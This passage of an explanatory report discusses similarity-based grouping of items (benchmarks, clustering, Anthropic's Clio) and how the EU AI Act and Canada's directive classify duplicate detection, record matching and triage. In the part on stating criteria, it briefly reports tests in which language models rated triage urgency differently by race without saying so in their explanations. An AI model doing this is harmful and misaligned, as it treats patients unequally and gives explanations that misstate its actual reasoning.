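similarity = w₁ × similarity in respect 1 + w₂ × similarity in respect 2 + …

Each person chooses their own weights, which add up to 1, and nobody records them. As with the grant applicants, the weights can decide which case is the closest match. Somebody who gives most weight to cause will find complaint 2 most like complaint 1, but will choose complaint 3 if they give most weight to harm instead.

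The researchers addressed this by specifying the respect in which two items should be compared. Workers read two picture captions and wrote one condition under which the captions were alike and one under which they differed. Other workers then rated the pair's similarity from 1 to 5 under each condition. For example, captions about a windsurfer and a surfer scored 5 for "the base of the object", because both people stand on a similar board, and 1 for "the way the object is propelled", because one uses wind and the other waves.

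The researchers tested models on this data, using a scale where 100 means a model ranks the pairs in the same order as people and 0 means no relation. SimCSE, a model that produces embeddings, scored 88.1 on ordinary similarity but only 1.9 when it had to take the conditions into account. Training it on examples raised this to 47.5, and GPT-4 reached 43.6. Current models are far stronger, so these scores are mainly of historical interest. They are still a reason to be careful with embeddings, because adding "compare by harm" to the text may barely change which items a program groups together.

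Poor labels may explain some of the low scores. The original team had found substantial agreement among raters on a sample of 100 examples. But when Tu, Xu and colleagues (2024) relabelled the validation data in *Linguistically Conditioned Semantic Textual Similarity*, they found discrepancies on 55% of the examples, which they attributed to mistakes in the original labels, badly defined conditions and an unclear task. Specifying the respect in which items should be compared therefore reduces the ambiguity but doesn't remove it. Comparing items by "harm", for example, could mean comparing the type of harm or how serious it is.

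Before deleting a duplicate, somebody also has to choose the threshold rating at which two items count as duplicates. *Semantic Conditional Similarity (SCS)* (2026) points out that the 1–5 scale has no principled boundary between similar and dissimilar.

### Clustering by a criterion written in words

Several methods let users describe the grouping they want in ordinary language. In *Image Clustering Conditioned on Text Criteria* (2023), a language model uses a description of each picture to label the picture according to the user's criterion, then combines the labels into the number of groups the user asked for. Users can add instructions such as "Merge similar clusters", but the model has to decide what "similar" means. The UK government's Consult tool has to make the same decision when it condenses topics.

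*ClusterLLM* (2023) separates the perspective of a grouping, such as topic, intent or emotion, from its granularity, or how fine the groups are. The housing officer has to decide both. If the assistant groups by cause but counts "something in the building is broken" as a single cause, all five complaints form one group, and merging them removes four from the list.

Users can also guide the software with a few examples. If the officer says that complaints 1 and 2 belong together, for instance, that already rules out grouping by harm or remedy. In *Large Language Models Enable Few-Shot Clustering*, Viswanathan, Gashteovski and colleagues (2023) used a language model to extend a small amount of expert guidance. The clusters routinely improved when the model enriched the text before clustering or supplied constraints during it.

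*Agentic Clustering* (2026) divides the work among several AI agents. The user can give a range for the number of groups and describe the purpose in free text. A coordinating agent passes both to all the others. On seven public tests, the method's average score was 47% higher than the best earlier method's.

The score is the adjusted Rand index, which compares a grouping with a reference grouping. It is 1 if they are identical and about 0 if they agree no more than expected by chance. Suppose the reference groups the five complaints by cause and an assistant groups them by harm. Each grouping puts two of the ten pairs together, but the groupings share no pairs, whereas 0.4 shared pairs would be expected by chance. The index is (0 − 0.4)/(2 − 0.4) = −0.25, although the assistant made no mistakes in sorting by harm. *Agentic Clustering* describes clustering as a problem with no single right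 answer, so the method's high scores are evidence that it can find the groupings the test makers had in mind.

The officer could check an assistant's consistency by submitting the complaints twice, in different orders, and using the same index to compare the two groupings. A score near 1 would mean the assistant had grouped them almost the same way both times, but it could still have used the wrong criterion.

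### How Anthropic groups conversations with Claude

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe software that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, built to study how people use its assistant without having staff read every conversation. Clio works in five steps:

1. A model answers a question about each conversation, such as what task the user wanted done.
2. A program turns the answers into embeddings and groups them with k-means.
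3. A model reads a sample of the answers in each group and writes a title and summary.
4. The software arranges the groups under broader headings.
5. Staff explore the results on a map or as a tree.

The question in the first step serves as a written criterion for which conversations count as alike. Tamkin and colleagues note that asking about a user's prompting style instead of the topic changes which conversations end up close together. In one of their examples, from a public collection of chats, someone asked a multiple-choice question about the American colonists' quarrel with England. Clio's question was about tasks, so the conversation was grouped with other multiple-choice questions on history and politics and then, one level up, with multiple-choice questions on any subject. A question about topics might have placed it with other conversations about the colonies.

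The broadest headings can hide large differences. A philosophical question about what is real and a request for help with a computer's graphics processor both came under "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields".

Staff also choose the number of groups, based on the amount of data. Tamkin and colleagues found that conversations vary continuously and do not form clearly separate clusters, so the boundary between two neighbouring groups depends partly on how many groups staff asked for.

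Anthropic checked each stage by hand. Reviewers judged 96% of 200 summaries accurate, and the main problem was that summaries of long conversations left out some of the user's requests. In a review of 5,904 assignments, about 3% of the conversations in a group did not clearly belong there.

A larger test used 19,476 invented conversations on 20 known subjects, and Clio sorted them with 94% accuracy. On invented conversations about harmful subjects, accuracy was 84%. The researchers supplied the broad categories for this test, so it shows that Clio can apply categories it is given. When Clio had to form its own, it put many questions about geopolitics under "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues". Tamkin and colleagues accept that this label is technically correct but does not describe a single coherent subject.

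To protect privacy, Clio drops any group with too few conversations or accounts, so unusual uses disappear from the results. Anthropic turns off this minimum for safety investigations, where staff need to find particular accounts. In one such investigation, Clio grouped conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but staff concluded that the accounts were working together and removed them.

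Tamkin and colleagues treat the groups as leads to check, and Anthropic does not automatically ban accounts because of them. They warn that a group's title may be too broad, and that the software can't establish what a user intended and is unsuited to finding a single case of extreme misuse. The housing officer should be equally careful, since the most serious complaint may be the only one of its kind.

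### What developers ask of their models

Two leading developers have published guidance on how their assistants should handle unclear requests. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) asks Claude to look for the most plausible meaning of a request, interpreting it "neither too literally nor too liberally". Claude should ask for clarification "in cases of genuine ambiguity" but not assume too much about what a user "really" wants. Under this guidance, grouping the complaints by cause would be a fair guess. Deleting the complaint about the sofa because another tenant also has a leaking roof would interpret "duplicates" too liberally. The constitution also asks Claude to consider the interests of people it isn't working for, which here would include the tenants.

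OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, whose October 2025 version told models to consider which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's goals and to ask questions where appropriate (OpenAI, 2025). Its example was a user who says "clean up my desktop" and loses all their files. A request to remove duplicates carries a similar risk. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, lists "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate" among the rules in an earlier version.

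OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec in October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company explains that models need to understand people's intentions as well as their specific instructions. The new version has a section on using memories and earlier conversations, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. Memory could help an assistant choose a criterion, for instance if the assistant knows the officer works in repairs. But it could mislead the assistant if the officer is preparing an insurance claim that day and needs the complaints grouped by harm.

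These documents describe intended behaviour. Anthropic warns that Claude may not always live up to the constitution, and KIberblick quotes OpenAI's statement that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

### Whether to ask, state the criterion or say nothing

Asking about every criterion would make assistants tedious to use. Suppose an assistant guesses the officer's criterion correctly 80% of the time, and answering a question takes the officer 60 seconds. The assistant could instead state its best guess and group the items by it. The officer would then spend 5 seconds reading the statement, plus 120 seconds getting a new grouping if the guess was wrong. That averages 5 + 0.2 × 120 = 29 seconds, so stating the criterion is better than asking. Asking is faster only if a wrong guess takes more than 275 seconds to correct.

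This calculation depends on the officer noticing a wrong guess. The officer is likely to notice a wrong grouping but much less likely to notice a wrong deletion, because the missing complaint is no longer in the list. The tenant who wrote it is harmed most and isn't there to object. An assistant should ask before it deletes the only copy of anything, or mark possible duplicates and leave them in place.

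A short explanation is enough if the user still has the original list, can easily ask for another grouping, and won't use the groups to decide how to treat people. For the five complaints, the assistant could write, "I grouped these by what broke. No tenant reported the same fault twice, so I deleted nothing." Removing exact copies of a file or sorting photos by date usually needs no explanation. If assistants explained every trivial choice, users would probably stop reading the explanations, including the important ones.

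An assistant has reason to disclose more when other people will rely on the result. A manager who receives the officer's list has not seen the conversation, so the criterion should appear in the list itself. The same applies when an assistant runs as part of an automated process and nobody is available to answer a question.

A stated criterion may also differ from the one the model used. In tests of emergency triage, language models gave different urgency levels to patients of different races without mentioning race in their explanations. The officer can at least check a few complaints against the stated rule. If the assistant says it grouped complaints by cause but put those about the boiler and the roof together, the groups don't match the rule.

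For a short list, the assistant can avoid choosing a criterion by making a table with one row per complaint and columns for cause, harm and remedy. The officer can then sort by any of the three without losing a complaint. With 5,000 complaints, nobody will read every row, so the choice of groups matters much more. It is well worth taking a minute to ask the officer which criterion to use.

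## How the EU AI Act classifies grouping, triage and duplicate detection

The EU's AI Act would impose few duties on a local council that used a general-purpose assistant to group tenants' complaints about repairs. If the council used the same assistant to rank applications for social housing by urgency, the system would count as "high-risk" and much stricter rules would apply. Classifying documents, linking records and finding duplicates fall between these two cases, and the Act often exempts them as routine.

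### The high-risk list and its exemption

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) describes two kinds of high-risk system. The first is AI in products already covered by their own safety laws, such as medical devices. The second is AI with a use listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight areas, including education, employment, essential services, migration and justice. High-risk systems are legal, but their providers (the organisations that develop them or have them developed) and deployers (the organisations that use them) must meet extra requirements.

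The Act's high-risk list includes emergency patient triage and systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits. It probably also includes software that finds similar cases for judges, because it covers AI that helps courts research and interpret the law. Public consultations are not among the list's eight areas, so a tool like the UK's Consult would fall outside the high-risk category, and the Act would not require a transparency record like the one the UK government published.

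Under Article 6(3), the provider of a listed system may treat it as not high-risk if it meets any one of four conditions:

1. It performs a narrow procedural task.
2. It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
3. It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review.
4. It performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

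Recital 53, one of the numbered paragraphs that explain the Act's aims, gives examples of narrow procedural tasks. They include classifying incoming documents into categories and detecting duplicates "among a large number of applications" (ai-act-law.eu, *Recital 53 Supplementing human activity and pattern recognition*). The reason it gives is that such tasks "pose only limited risks", wherever they are used.

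This is a fair description of finding two identical files. It is less convincing when people could disagree about whether two items are the same, and the recital does not define a duplicate. If two applications came from different people and an office deletes one as a duplicate, it has decided the outcome for the person whose application it deleted.

### The Commission's draft guidelines

On 19 May 2026 the European Commission published its interpretation of these rules in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. The guidelines will not be binding. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems* points out that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, although national authorities are expected to follow the Commission.

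The Commission extended its consultation on the draft to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026). There was no sign of the final version by early December, so its wording may still differ from the draft.

The Commission wants authorities to read the exemption narrowly, because it is an exception to rules that protect fundamental rights. A system does not perform a "narrow procedural task" if it makes a "value judgement" about data that matter for the decision. The draft's examples of such judgements are labelling documents as "useful" or "less useful" and giving them a score or rank.

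In a worked example, a program that handles visa applications may scan each file, convert it to text and put it in a fixed folder, such as "identity documents" or "travel itinerary". It may also mark exact duplicate attachments. It may not hide documents, rank them in a way that evaluates them, suggest next steps or assess whether the applicant is credible.

The Commission therefore finds value judgements in scores and rankings but not in fixed categories, although somebody has to choose the categories too. That choice usually does little harm. But suppose an employer's letter confirms both the dates of a trip and the applicant's permanent job. If the program files it under "travel itinerary", an official looking for evidence that the applicant will return home may never open it.

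A provider cannot obtain the exemption just by adding a human check or splitting a system into parts that look harmless. The Commission judges components together when their joint output materially influences a decision about an individual. A duplicate detector can therefore keep its exemption only if it is separable from the rest of the system and does not contribute to such an output. Most offices that look for duplicates use the result, so the exemption usually depends on what counts as a material influence.

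A system that profiles people cannot qualify for the exemption. The Act takes its definition of profiling from EU data protection law, which covers automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, economic situation or behaviour. Sorting people by age, sex or height counts as profiling only if the purpose is to predict or conclude something about them.

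The third condition allows software to check whether officials treat like cases alike. For example, a program may compare completed benefit decisions with earlier ones in similar cases and report any that differ. It is not allowed to work out criteria from the old decisions and propose a new result, and a person must properly review whatever it reports. The program needs a criterion for which earlier cases are similar, but the draft doesn't explain how to choose one. As with the two thefts, a poor choice could make a correct decision look like a deviation.

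### Three tasks in a benefits office

The table applies the draft to an invented office that pays a benefit to families on low incomes who do not own a car.

| Task | Likely classification | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Marking identical attachments | Exempt | Nothing is hidden or evaluated |
| Showing an official records that may belong to the applicant | Unclear | Linking data can be preparatory, but the program must judge which records match |
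| Merging records and labelling the applicant ineligible | High-risk | The system evaluates eligibility |
| Ranking applications by urgency | High-risk | The order affects who gets help and when |

If an applicant uploads the same payslip twice, a program can compare the files' exact hashes and mark one as a duplicate. The exemption clearly covers this, but it may not be necessary, because the Act does not apply to simple software that only follows rules written by people, such as marking files with the same hash as duplicates.

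Near-copies are harder to classify. Payslips for March and April may differ only in the month and the amount. A program with a loose threshold could mark the April payslip as a duplicate, and if it also hid the file, the official would see one month's income instead of two. Under the visa example, the program would not be allowed to hide it. If the program only marks the payslip and the official can still open both, the draft is unclear about how to classify the program, because its example covers exact duplicates while the recital mentions duplicates in general.

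The recital's example is software that finds duplicate applications, not duplicate attachments. Such software may have to decide whether two applicants with similar names are the same person.

**Matching applicants to other records.** A provider of matching software could argue that it is not high-risk because recital 53 lists "linking data to other data sources" among the preparatory tasks. But many matching programs score each pair of records, and the draft treats scoring data as a value judgement. Under the draft, a system is also high-risk if it cross-references external databases and then generates a decision on eligibility. So is software that flags applications for possible fraud, even when an official investigates each one, because a flag can lead to delay or refusal. Telangana's system, which linked claimants to cars and labelled families ineligible, would clearly be high-risk in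 the EU.

It is less clear whether the exemption covers software that only links records. Suppose one product shows the official the applicant's record beside any vehicle records with a similar name and address, without a score or a label. Another merges every pair of records whose similarity is above a threshold, so the official sees a single profile that includes a car. The provider of the merging product would find it hard to claim the exemption, because the official can no longer see that the link is a guess. The provider of the side-by-side product has a better case, though its program must also apply a threshold to decide which vehicle records to show.

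The harm also depends on what officials do with the suggestions. If the side-by-side product suggests 200 links among 10,000 applicants and 60 are wrong, officials who accept every link will wrongly refuse 60 people, while officials who check each link carefully may refuse nobody by mistake. The classification is the same in both cases because it depends on the purpose and conditions of use that the provider intends.

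A court might also regard the matching as profiling, in which case neither product could be exempt. The office matches records to learn whether the applicant owns a car, which is part of their economic situation. On the other hand, deciding whether two records describe the same person is a judgement about identity and arguably evaluates nothing about that person. The draft guidelines' examples for benefits do not include a system that only matches records. The final guidelines should add one, since a false match can leave a family without income.

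The draft is mostly clear about systems that rank people by urgency. It classifies a system as high-risk if it ranks applicants for social housing by urgency, sets priorities for limited home-care hours, or decides whose application for unemployment support comes first. Even if everyone is eventually paid, the order determines how long each person waits. A program that judges urgency from people's circumstances will usually be profiling them, which rules out the exemption. Sorting applications by arrival date would not involve profiling.

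The same reasoning applies to emergency departments. The European Commission's website includes examples of systems that prioritise patients without assessing them clinically. Triage software that does assess patients clinically may be a medical device. It can then be high-risk under the product rules, where the Article 6(3) exemption is not available. Audits have found that language models may rate the same patient differently because of sex or past visits, which is a good reason to keep triage in the stricter category.

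Some sorting affects waiting times without ranking cases. The draft places a tool outside the high-risk category if it only recommends which office or official should assess an application. Suppose such a tool sends some applications to a specialist team with a ten-week queue and the rest to a general team with a two-week queue. An applicant whose case goes to the specialists by mistake waits eight weeks longer, even though the tool did not rate the case's urgency.

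The draft makes a similarly fine distinction between flags. A program that detects incomplete forms and starts returning them to applicants can be exempt, while one that flags irregularities is high-risk, even though both cause delay. The distinction makes sense if "incomplete" means that a box is blank, which anybody can verify, but it is harder to defend if the program must decide whether a written answer is detailed enough.

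The draft also exempts software that summarises medical reports for an official who decides on healthcare benefits, provided the official reviews the relevant information in the reports. A summary has to leave some facts out, and choosing which ones to omit seems very close to labelling them "less useful". The safeguard therefore depends on officials reading the reports, even though the software is meant to save them that work.

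### The provider's own assessment

The provider decides whether its system qualifies, and no authority has to approve the decision in advance. Before selling the system or putting it into service, the provider must write an assessment that describes:

- what the system is for
- why it would otherwise count as high-risk
- which of the four conditions it meets, and why
- why it does not profile people.

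National authorities can ask for this document, reclassify the system and order corrections. They can also fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

A council that adapts a general-purpose assistant to rank housing applications may become the provider of a high-risk system, because it has changed the assistant's purpose. It would then have to meet the provider's obligations, perhaps with far less expertise than the company that built the assistant.

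Providers must also register exempted systems in an EU database. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the AI Act and reduced what they must disclose there. The original list of required information, reproduced by Springlex, included a short summary of the provider's grounds for the exemption and the EU countries where the system was available. The amendment deleted both items. The entry must still include the system's purpose, whether it is in use, and which of the four conditions the provider relies on.

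A member of the public could therefore learn that a matching program is exempt as a "preparatory task", but not why the provider thinks so or whether their country uses it. The public cannot see the database entries for migration, border control and law enforcement, so a visa applicant could not look up the kind of software described in the Commission's example.

### Civil society and business

In EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), the digital rights network and eight other organisations, including Amnesty International, criticise the exemption and the shorter register entries. They regard Article 6(3) as a victory for industry lobbyists, because it gives providers wide discretion to decide that their own systems are not high-risk. They argue that this discretion requires real transparency, and that the information missing from the register will make it harder for researchers and affected people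 to check providers' decisions. However, they welcome the negotiators' decision to keep registration for exempted systems, which the Commission had proposed abolishing. Without it, even the authorities might not have known which providers had exempted themselves.

*EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), by the law firm William Fry, reports that businesses had been asking for rigorous guidance on classification. This is limited evidence of what companies think about the exemption itself. The European Parliament and Council justified the shorter entries on grounds that many businesses would share, namely that the entries reduce costs and the systems concerned do not pose a significant risk.

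Cost is a weak argument against publishing the summary of grounds, because providers must still write the full assessment for the authorities, and publishing a few sentences of it would take little extra work. Companies' concern about revealing how their products work may be a stronger objection, but a short summary can leave out the code and the exact threshold. The claim that these systems pose little risk assumes that providers have classified them correctly, and outsiders would use the summary to check that.

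### When the rules start

The rules for systems on the Annex III list, including the duty to register exempted systems, start on 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than originally planned. The rules for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028, so triage software that counts as a medical device may have eight months longer to comply than other triage software.

The delay happened partly because technical standards were not ready. Standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and European Parliament Research reports that they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems by October 2026.

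Many existing systems will have longer to comply, because the rules apply to a system already on the market when they start only if its design later changes significantly. The provider may also keep selling new copies of the same model. EDRi argues that this encourages companies to release products before the deadline. Systems intended for public authorities, which would include most software for matching benefit applicants, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but a private hospital could keep using an unchanged triage system indefinitely.

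These rules may lead to disputes about what counts as a significant change. A vendor that lowers the matching threshold changes which people the software merges, even if it alters only one number in the code.

### What affected people can demand

People have much stronger rights when a system is high-risk. A deployer that uses one to make or support decisions about people must tell them it is doing so. The deployer must also assign trained staff to oversee the system, and the provider must design it so that those staff can understand its limits and override its output. This oversight would help with false matches only if officials could see the two original records and had time to compare them.

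Public bodies, and private companies that provide public services, must usually carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a system on the list. They must identify who is likely to be affected, what harm the system could do and how people will oversee it. An affected person cannot require an assessment, but for most uses public authorities must publish a summary of the findings.

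The 2026 amendment lets deployers avoid duplicate work by reusing relevant parts of the data protection assessment they may already have to make. EDRi fears that some deployers will treat that assessment as sufficient, although it may miss harms that do not come from personal data. For instance, a welfare office could protect its records well and still use an eligibility rule that ignores family size.

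Anyone significantly and adversely affected by a decision based on a listed high-risk system can ask the deployer for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. If a family is refused a benefit because the software linked them to a car, they should therefore be able to learn about that link. It is less certain whether the explanation must include the fields compared or the score needed for a match. Without at least the details of the vehicle record, the family would struggle to prove that the car belongs to somebody else.

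None of these rights under the AI Act applies if the system is validly exempt. An affected person can still complain to the national authority that the provider misclassified the system, and can use data protection law to have false personal data corrected. Both options are more useful to someone who already knows about the match.

The amendment also allows providers and deployers of systems that are not high-risk to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or religion, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct certain biases. A vendor could then test whether its software makes more false matches in one community than in another. EDRi objects that the change normalises the use of highly sensitive data in AI. The amendment does not require anyone to run such a test, so people may face the privacy risk even if their software is never tested for false matches.

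### Canada's algorithmic impact assessment

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019, covers software that assists or replaces federal officials in making administrative decisions about people. Before using such a system, a department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire about the decision, the data, the people affected and the safeguards. The answers, rather than a list like the AI Act's, determine which of four impact levels the system falls under.

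The level determines the department's duties. At the two highest levels, a person must make the final decision. The questionnaire also asks whether the algorithm is a trade secret and whether it is difficult to explain, and answering yes raises the score. Departments must publish the results.

Canada would probably require an assessment of software that matches benefit applicants to vehicle records if officials used the matches to decide claims. The developer could not avoid the assessment by describing the matching as preparatory. The public would also see the assessment's answers about the particular system and its use, whereas the EU register gives only brief details of an exempted product.

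The Canadian rules have a much narrower reach, because they apply to federal departments but not to provinces, most hospitals or private companies. They also rely on self-assessment, so a department that underestimates the effect of a false match can end up with lighter duties. The questionnaire does not require a department to state what it counts as alike, so a department could publish a complete assessment without revealing how similar two names must be before its software treats them as one person.
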